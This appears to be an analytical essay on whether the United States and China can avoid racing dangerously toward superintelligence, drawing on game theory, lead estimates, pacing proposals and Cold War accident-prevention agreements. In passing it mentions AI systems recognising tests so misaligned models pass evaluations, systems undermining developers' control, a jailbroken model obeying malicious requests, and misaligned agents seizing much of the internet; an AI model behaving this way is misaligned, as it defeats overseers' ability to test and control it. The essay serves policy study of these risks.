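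Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War races. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" but didn't prove it. The Americans believed they were behind and had built more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These examples fit the model only loosely, because they show states speeding up rather than cutting precautions.

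The information in this model is about what rivals can do. The states already know how bad each thinks a disaster would be, so the results are not a reason to avoid sharing evidence of danger. But a visit to a rival's laboratory might reveal both its capabilities and its fears. If two countries were nearly level and a small lead could decide the race, a visit meant to build trust could make them more reckless.

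### Proving restraint without giving away secrets

Inspections may reveal other secrets too. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state learns how to attack or outbuild the other. They show that if monitoring revealed nothing else, states could always agree on enough of it, however great the temptation to cheat.

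Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed them because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

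Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be relatively easy to monitor. Satellites could spot the enormous data centres it would need, and governments could keep them separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn little else. They accept that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or found ways to use much less computing power. Inspectors could also learn how a laboratory trains its models and use the method elsewhere, a risk that doesn't arise with missile inspections because inspectors can't take the missiles with them.

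Admitting an accident also gives away secrets. A full report would show what the AI could do, how it got past its safeguards and where the country's defences were weak. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat because the truth would have exposed a banned weapons programme. Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. If Washington and Beijing set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, they would have to resist the same temptation to hide them.

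### What might make the danger common knowledge

Scientific reports can help governments see the same evidence and know that others have seen it. The most ambitious is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. But on loss of control, the first edition made it common knowledge only that experts disagreed, with some thinking it implausible and others likely.

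The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with a remit that excludes military uses. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, so China can't assume that the American government accepts the panel's conclusions.

Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants including Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao warned that some systems already showed signs of undermining their developers' control. Each government can therefore see that leading scientists on the other side are worried, but not whether that side's leaders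 agree.

In July 2026, President Xi called for measures against AI risks, as Greminger (2026) notes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, but President Trump said of the AI race that same month, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, hopes that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two countries to negotiate. That may be so, but each would also have to convince the other that it sees the threat before either could safely hold back.

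States may find it easier to establish common knowledge of other AI dangers than of loss of control. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that governments are converging on four risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It describes loss of control as the most debated of the four and the hardest to define.

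Shared testing could be more convincing than statements, because officials from both countries would together watch a system misbehave. An international network of government AI safety institutes had carried out three joint tests by July 2025, but China was not a founding member.

The two countries have instead developed separate arrangements. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme, focused on cybersecurity, that would give the government up to 30 days' access to new models. Such policies suggest that each country takes some of the dangers seriously, but they don't give either country access to the other's results. Joint tests on openly published models would expose few secrets, though they might reveal little about either country's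 most advanced systems.

A public accident might do more than any of these. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. After that, no government could doubt that the others had noticed the danger, and by September they had agreed on a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that might affect their neighbours.

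The AI incidents of 2026 were public, but people who already feared loss of control saw them as confirmation, while others blamed how the tests were set up. An accident would probably have to do far more damage to settle the argument. Such an accident might also reveal that the country responsible was ahead, which would give its rivals a new reason to race.

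## Racing safely: whether a leader that aligns its own AI still needs its rivals

Two governments that knew they both feared losing control of AI could still race if one of them expected to win safely. Unlike the victor in an all-out nuclear war, a country that built superintelligence and kept control of it would still have its cities and would gain an economic and military lead.

Some of these gains arrive long before superintelligence. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the developers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government with such a model could use it to break into a rival's systems before the rival had fixed the flaws. A government that holds back gives up benefits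 like these to avoid a catastrophe that might never happen.

The better a state becomes at preventing accidents, the more it stands to gain from racing. In the worked example with no concern for relative gains, racing alone is worth 0 when the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If the state can cut that risk to 1%, racing alone is worth 0.9, compared with 0.5 for joint restraint. A government might therefore decide to stay ahead and make its own AI safe rather than seek an agreement.

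### The case for leading

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out this strategy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the most dangerous period to be an intelligence explosion, and argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall et al.) because the United States could "cash in" part of that lead to do extra work on alignment. A country with a rival just behind it would not have that time. Once safely ahead, the United States could negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

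In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* finds much the same strategy in his June 2026 essay.

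By September 2026, Amodei also wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the hacking of Hugging Face had alarmed him. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but he argues that researchers can learn far more from current models. If he is right, a month of safety research is more useful late in the race than early on, which is a good argument for building a lead first and using it later to slow down for safety research.

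The political scientist Sarah Kreps has a different reason for speed. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the greatest danger lies in the uncertain years before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. Faster development would shorten that period, and AGI might help leaders foresee how a crisis could escalate.

Kreps's argument supports safe racing less than it seems to. She assumes that rivals can observe each other's progress, but a country protecting a lead has reason to hide its work. She also expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, little of the uncertain period is left for racing to shorten. Kreps's own historical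 example, the Berlin, Korean and Cuban crises between 1945 and 1962, also comes from the years after the atomic bomb had arrived, so uncertainty about a new technology can continue after it arrives.

Safe racing works only if all of the following are true:

- The lead is long enough for the necessary safety work.
- The leader really spends it on that work.
- The leader can tell whether its AI is aligned.
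- The lead survives theft and imitation.
- The rival doesn't attack first.
- The leader can cope with a misaligned AI that someone else builds.

### How long the lead is

Most recent American estimates put the US lead over China in AI at six to nine months. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put it at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November. Later that month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

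*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives a different impression, putting the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. Both measures could be right, because gaining a few points on a test may take months, and scores bunch together when the best models can answer nearly every question.

The size of the lead depends partly on computing power. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same level of capability with fewer chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose a rival has the leader's algorithms but only a tenth of its computing power. It will reach the leader's present level when algorithms are ten times as efficient, which takes

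log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years

or about 15 months, other things equal. The table gives the delay in months for other cases.

| Leader's computing power compared with its rival's | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 12 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 times | 21 | 13 | 9 |
| 11 times | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| 36 times | 39 | 24 | 17 |

Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing power. At Ho and colleagues' rate, that should give it a lead of about 13 months, which is longer than most observers think it has. Two likely reasons for the difference are that Chinese developers copy American advances and that several American companies split the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers.

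Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's computing power. In this calculation, raising the advantage from seven times to 11 adds only about three months to the lead, and a 24-month lead would require 36 times China's computing power. But the calculation may understate the benefit, because a country with more chips can also run more experiments and find better algorithms first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

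Nobody knows how much time alignment needs, but Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. A leader that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead before it falls behind. If it is six months ahead and stops, its rival catches up in six months. If it halves its speed, the rival takes a year to catch up, but the leader makes six months' worth of progress in that year, so it still gains only six months.

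The present lead is therefore too short to provide the time Amodei wants. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be long enough, but only if the United States used up the whole lead and let China draw level, which would defeat the purpose of staying ahead.

An intelligence explosion would let the leader make more progress in each month of its lead, but it wouldn't lengthen the lead. If progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old rate, which might be enough for a decisive advantage. But if the rival could make the same leap six months later, the leader would have only those six months to make a far more powerful system safe.

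### Whether the leader would spend it

Game theory gives some reason to expect a leader to be careful. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the leader uses its lead to improve safety if even the smallest lead guarantees victory. But a real leader wouldn't know exactly how far ahead it was, and it would have to slow down just as its AI was becoming most profitable.

OpenAI's record is discouraging. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it had not kept the promise. Brundage notes that the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. By 2025, companies typically gave outsiders days or weeks to test a new model, though two years earlier they had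 sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change.

A national lead also gives any one company little room to slow down. If the leading American company did so alone, it would probably fall behind another American company well before a Chinese one caught up. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and he says some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles. Racing safely probably requires an agreement among American companies, though it may not require one with China.

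A government could instead order all its companies to slow down, if it wanted to. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes a later White House accord that recommends placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, as Anthropic has begun to do. This is some progress, but letting outsiders watch development is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying it.

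### Knowing when AI is safe

Extra months help only if developers can tell whether their alignment work has succeeded. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and a test catches 80% of misaligned models while passing every safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 8%. Passing a second, equally accurate and independent test would reduce that to under 2%. But if every misaligned model that passes the first test also passes the second, the chance stays at about 8%, however many such tests the developer has time to run.

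This is a realistic concern, since advanced systems can often recognise a test. Embedded evaluators could help by checking how a company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. They would also have less reason than the company to approve a model that was ready to sell. Amodei hopes researchers will learn to look inside a model and see what it is doing, which would make a lead much more useful. Until then, a leader might use up its whole lead and still not know whether it was safe to continue.

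### Theft, imitation and attack

A leader can also lose its lead suddenly if a rival steals its model. Brundage thinks the leading AI companies are far from able to stop a capable state from doing this. The thief would still need enough chips to run and adapt the model, but it could skip the months of research and training that produced it, and it could remove the safeguards.

Developers can imitate a stronger model by training their own on its answers. This method, called distillation, doesn't require breaking into the other developer's systems. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier by distilling American models on a large scale and getting around export controls.

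Recent evidence suggests that much of the American lead consists of knowledge, which is easier to steal than chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. He also disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but a rival that obtained the right algorithms might need fewer chips to catch up than the policymakers behind export controls assume.

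A government could protect its lead with much stricter secrecy, but this would make it harder for researchers to share safety work and for the public to debate the risks. It would also make it harder for a rival to see that the leader was being careful, and a frightened rival would have more reason to attack.

The length of the lead creates a similar problem. Katzke and Futerman observe that a rival might tolerate a race it thought it could win. A close race therefore gives the rival less reason to attack, but it leaves no time for safety. A lead long enough to provide that time may convince the rival that only sabotage or war can save it.

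### When someone else loses control

Even if the leader succeeds in building safe AI, a rival six months or a year behind can still build a similar system and lose control of it. Other developers may follow, since better algorithms will let them do more with ordinary hardware. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

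In the worked example, suppose a leader has reduced its own risk of catastrophe to 1%, but its rival later builds the same technology with a 10% risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 10.9%

Even if the leader keeps the whole prize, racing is now worth about −0.09 instead of 0.9 to a state with no concern for relative gains. Joint restraint is still worth 0.5. Racing would become the better choice again only if the leader cut the rival's risk to about 4%, by preventing three of every five catastrophes the rival would otherwise cause. A state with a *k* of 1 would race anyway, because it tolerates a total risk of up to 13.6%.

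Amodei expects well-aligned AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. It could fix software vulnerabilities before a hostile system exploited them, or detect that system as it spread. The leader's AI would also be more advanced than the hostile one. This is the most promising answer to the problem, and it might well work against an AI that relied on hacking.

The argument that a leader could rely on its own aligned AI for protection is less convincing where attack is easier than defence. A system that helped create a new disease could do great harm before anyone made and distributed a vaccine, even if a better AI designed one in an afternoon. The danger may also come soon. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A leader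 would have to build its defences before its rivals' AI became that capable, and persuade other countries to install them.

### Leading first and negotiating later

Advocates of safe racing can reply that a leader can still reach an agreement with its rivals, and that its lead may make one easier to get. Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. A rival far behind has less hope of winning and more reason to accept limits. In a close race, both governments may be afraid to slow their companies down.

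The one clear precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union refused the terms the United States proposed for international control of atomic bombs in 1946, even though the United States had a monopoly on them. A weaker state may see an agreement as a way to make its inferiority permanent, and it has little assurance that a leader that later gains a decisive advantage will keep its promises.

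Each month the leader spends on alignment also takes a month off the advantage that was supposed to persuade its rival to negotiate. It would have to negotiate early, while still well ahead, or at the end, from near equality. Aschenbrenner wanted the lead to provide both time for safety work and bargaining power, but a lead of six to nine months may not be enough for both.

Sharing alignment methods is an easier way to reduce the danger from a rival because it needs no agreement. Amodei hopes that published safety techniques will spread to other companies. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research might succeed even if other attempts at cooperation failed, and that it would make the first state to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it.

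A rival must still choose to use the methods it is given. If a method added three months to development, a country trying to catch up might skip it. Chinese companies have so far published less about safety than American ones. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety tests by 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests after testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That test measured resistance to misuse, not alignment, but it suggests that a leader can't count on its rivals to match its precautions.

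### Plans that combine a lead with an agreement

Several recent proposals don't treat leading and agreeing as alternatives. They differ mainly in when the agreement comes and who keeps the lead.

| Proposal | What happens to the lead | Role of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The United States builds it, then spends part of it on safety | Comes later, on American terms |
| Amodei, 2026 | Democracies keep it through export controls while slowing development | Companies and democracies first, China if possible |
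| *AI 2040: Plan A*, 2026 | Monitored projects stay ahead of unmonitored ones | Needed from the start, to monitor computing power |
| MacAskill, 2026 | Countries would jointly govern the intelligence explosion | A global convention |

Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to a post on the LessWrong forum, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the plan would let developers publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. The monitored projects would still have to advance fast enough to stay ahead of anyone using smaller, unmonitored clusters.

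The same post argues that Kaplan's figures undermine this plan. If developers can train some of the best models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, dangerous training might fit on unmonitored clusters. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of Anthropic's models and that the strongest may have used more. That would give governments more time, but the minimum size of cluster they had to monitor would still shrink every year.

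William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, set out his proposal in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026). Unlike Aschenbrenner, he would not let the leading country set the rules. His approach could reassure states that are behind, but the leader would have to share control when its lead was most valuable.

### Pacing by AI companies

AI companies have begun to discuss how they might slow down together. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have. He doesn't want to stop all training. In his November essay, he proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

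Companies that agree to limit how fast they develop AI need a way to measure their progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI.

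In his December paper, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One difficulty is that developers add important abilities, such as writing code and solving scientific problems, in later training that leaves loss unchanged. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system.

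In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the resources for research instead. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power that it uses to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. It would log its chips' activity for auditors to check. Dean and Larsen admit that companies could evade a basic version, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic already reports how it divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents.

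Pacing would make it much easier for a leading country to use its lead for safety, because no company would lose its place by being careful. But if only American companies slowed down, each month of delay would bring China a month closer, unless export controls slowed China equally. Amodei says pacing could preserve the American lead, and he wants to keep those controls while seeking an agreement with Beijing. The longer the delay, the more his plan would depend on either the controls or an agreement.

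### What the leader would still need

A leader can test its own AI properly without its rival's permission, and while its lead lasts, it doesn't have to trust the rival to slow down. If testing requires only a short delay, safe racing is therefore an alternative to joint restraint. Safe racing is also much better than racing without precautions, which would use the lead only to get further ahead.

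The outcome then depends on how powerful the leader becomes. If its AI gives it a decisive advantage, it might be able to stop every other country from building an unsafe system without needing an agreement. But its rivals would have had strong reason to attack before it gained that advantage, and a single undetected error in its own AI could be fatal. If the leader doesn't gain such an advantage, its rivals have less reason to rush an attack, but they will eventually build similar systems, and the leader's safety will depend on their care as well as its own.

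The second case is more likely if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser of an AI race. The leader could then keep competing for markets and military strength, but it would want its rivals to use reliable alignment methods, protect dangerous models from theft and give warning when something went wrong. It could offer to help with all three without giving up its lead, though it couldn't force a nuclear-armed rival to accept.

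## Cold War accident-prevention agreements alongside the arms race

Between 1963 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union signed six main agreements to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a war. None limited how many weapons either side could have.

| Year | Agreement | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | 28,133 | 4,238 |
| 1971 | Accidents Measures | 25,830 | 13,092 |
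| 1972 | Incidents at Sea | 26,516 | 14,478 |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 23,575 | 43,000 |
| 1988 | Missile launch notification | 23,205 | 41,000 |
| 1989 | Dangerous military activities | 22,217 | 39,000 |

The American numbers come from the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014). The Soviet numbers are outside estimates listed in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which gives a peak of 45,000 in 1986. NTI's *Russia Nuclear Overview* gives a peak of about 40,000. By either figure, the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold after the hotline agreement.

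The American total peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and then fell as the United States retired older short-range and air-defence weapons. But the United States was also fitting several warheads to each long-range missile, and the number of warheads that could reach the Soviet Union roughly doubled in the 1970s. Both arsenals were shrinking by the time of the last three agreements, so mainly the first three coincided with a build-up.

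### What the two governments promised

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. That December, the United States proposed direct links between capitals, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The June 1963 agreement required each government to keep its end of a teleprinter line working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either government to send any.

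The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that planes leaving American carriers were going to the ship's aid. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have mistaken the planes for an attack.

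The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 grew out of the talks on limiting strategic arms. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* explains that a technical fault, a human error or an unauthorised act might cause a nuclear disaster despite elaborate precautions. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against such events and to improve them "as it deems necessary". It also had to:

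- tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war, and try to make the weapon harmless;
- report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they might create such a risk;
- give notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which would exchange notices of some missile launches over a dedicated link. A 1988 agreement extended the notices to every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. Each side had to give at least 24 hours' warning of the date, the launch area and the expected landing area.

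The 1989 agreement dealt with forces operating near each other. It covered accidental border crossings, dangerous use of lasers, disruption in areas where both sides had agreed to take special care, and harmful interference with command networks. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), if one side reported such interference and the other found that its own activities were the cause, the side responsible had to act quickly to end the interference.

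### Collisions at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the best test of whether such promises work, because the two navies met constantly. On 10 May 1967, a Soviet destroyer was trying to get a close look at the American aircraft carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan, and the destroyer *Walker* was trying to keep it away. One observer counted 14 times that the Soviet ship came within 100 yards before the two ships collided, according to the Naval Historical Foundation. The next day, *Walker* collided with another Soviet destroyer.

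Each government blamed the other. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) recounts that the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, took the fenders hanging from *Walker*'s side as proof that the Americans had planned the collision. A US senator wanted the Pentagon to review its plans in case it had to use force. The US Navy also misidentified the first Soviet ship, and American histories repeated the mistake for decades.

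In March 1968, the United States proposed talks. Two months later, a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes by the carrier *Essex*, killing the bomber's crew. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

The US-Soviet rivalry had not eased when the two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement. In March 1971, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the US Navy, told senators that the US Navy would lose a conventional war against the Soviet navy, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Yet naval officers needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to the practical nature of the talks, which the officers kept away from political attention.

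The rules required ships to stay well clear of each other. Soviet negotiators had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused. Ships watching the other side's vessels could not endanger them. The rules also banned simulating attacks, shining lights on a ship's bridge and flying aerobatics over ships. The Federation of American Scientists notes that each side also had to give notice of dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead, and report incidents through naval attachés.

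### The yearly meetings

The two navies also met every year to review incidents. Before the first review, in May 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation to show no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel joked that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, reports that the Soviet admiral praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of the visit. The delegations then extended the ban on simulated attacks to protect merchant ships.

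The meetings survived the end of détente, the 1970s period of better relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy counted eight violations around one of its ships, the *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. The Navy's chief considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to complain and that a delay might let the Soviets claim a breach, and the delegation went to Moscow as planned. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan, and that the Americans declined the more lavish entertainment.

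Complaints also changed behaviour on both sides. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans complained about them. His navy had changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. That autumn, Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreck of a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped.

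### Whether the agreement caused the improvement

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), citing another writer, reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the navies met. If encounters had also fallen, from 1,000 a year to 400, each one would have been just as likely to lead to an incident as before.

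Encounters had probably become more common, because the Soviet navy was growing and sailing further from home. Better political relations are a more plausible alternative explanation, since the agreement was signed at the height of détente. But Lehman said in 1985, after several years of bad relations, that incidents were still far below 1960s and early 1970s levels. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

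The agreement probably helped, though much of the evidence comes from naval officers and officials who were proud of it. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* also judges it largely successful, with some deficiencies. The rules did little about submerged submarines, and in March 1984 the carrier *Kitty Hawk* struck a Soviet nuclear submarine surfacing in the Sea of Japan.

The rules also couldn't settle disagreements about where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The American ships were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage that the Soviets disputed.

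### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States also helped its rival prevent accidents without signing an agreement. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft with a single American sentry guarding them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for the weapons in Europe.

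That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan, and a journal printed his speech the following year. This is good evidence that the Soviets could have learned about the locks. The evidence that Washington wanted them to is weaker, because it comes largely from later accounts by officials and scholars. The Soviet Union did fit its own locks, but its leaders already had reason to fear losing control of the weapons to their own officers, so it is unclear how much the American example mattered.

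Sharing the idea gave away very little, because a lock doesn't make a missile fly further or hit more accurately, and the Soviets could design their own once they knew it was possible. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in 2024 that complex safety technology is much harder to share, because engineers may have to work together closely enough to reveal sensitive designs.

The recipient also has to trust the technology. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan permissive action links but decided that the law didn't allow it. According to The New York Times in 2007, Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might hide a switch that could disable their weapons. A government offered a rival's tools for controlling AI might suspect the same, although if the methods were published, it could inspect them and build its own version.

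### Why relative gains mattered less

These arrangements mostly avoided the problem of relative gains because both sides benefited about equally. Suppose a warning system spares each state 5 units of expected loss and costs it 0.1. Each gains 4.9, and because the gains are equal, the deal is worth 4.9 to each state under Grieco's formula, however large *k* is. If one state gained 4 and its rival 6, the deal would be worth 4 − 2*k* to the first state, which would still accept it unless *k* was above 2.

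Each side also gave up little under the agreements, so neither risked much by trusting the other. If the warning system works only when both states take part, a state that takes part alone loses 0.1. Taking part is therefore worthwhile for a state that sees more than a 2% chance that its rival will too. In the worked example of the AI race, by contrast, a state had to be at least 34% confident that its rival would hold back.

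Finally, the agreements required neither side to reveal much. Coe and Vaynman think arms control usually fails because inspections expose too much, but the Incidents at Sea agreement needed no inspectors because each crew could see whether the other was keeping the rules. A notice of a missile test gave the other side roughly the information it would have got from its satellites anyway.

Some concern for relative gains remained. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain, points out that the 1972 agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige by treating it as the US Navy's equal. He opposes a similar agreement with China partly because the extra prestige might help the Chinese navy win a larger share of the defence budget.

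The United States and China signed a weaker maritime agreement in 1998. It also provided for yearly consultations, but the U.S. Naval Institute notes that it left out the special signals the American and Soviet navies had developed. The agreement didn't prevent a collision in April 2001 between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane, which killed the Chinese pilot. Pedrozo thinks the more basic problem is that China objects to American surveillance near its coast, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their navies to sail freely.

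### The crises of 1983

In 1983, the most dangerous year of the late Cold War, the agreements did much less than they might have. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be a false alarm. In November, some Soviet forces went on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, though historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

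There is no public record of either government using the hotline in any of these episodes. The Soviet Union also did not tell the United States about Petrov's alarm, which became widely known only after the Cold War. The 1971 agreement required a report only if the alarm could create a risk of war, and Soviet officials might have argued that Petrov had removed that risk by recognising the mistake. Reporting the alarm would also have shown the Americans that the Soviet warning system was unreliable.

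The United States was no more forthcoming. In November 1979, a computer at its air defence headquarters displayed a simulated Soviet attack as if it were real. After the American press reported the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about the danger. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, privately warned that such false alarms were not rare and said that complacency about them worried him.

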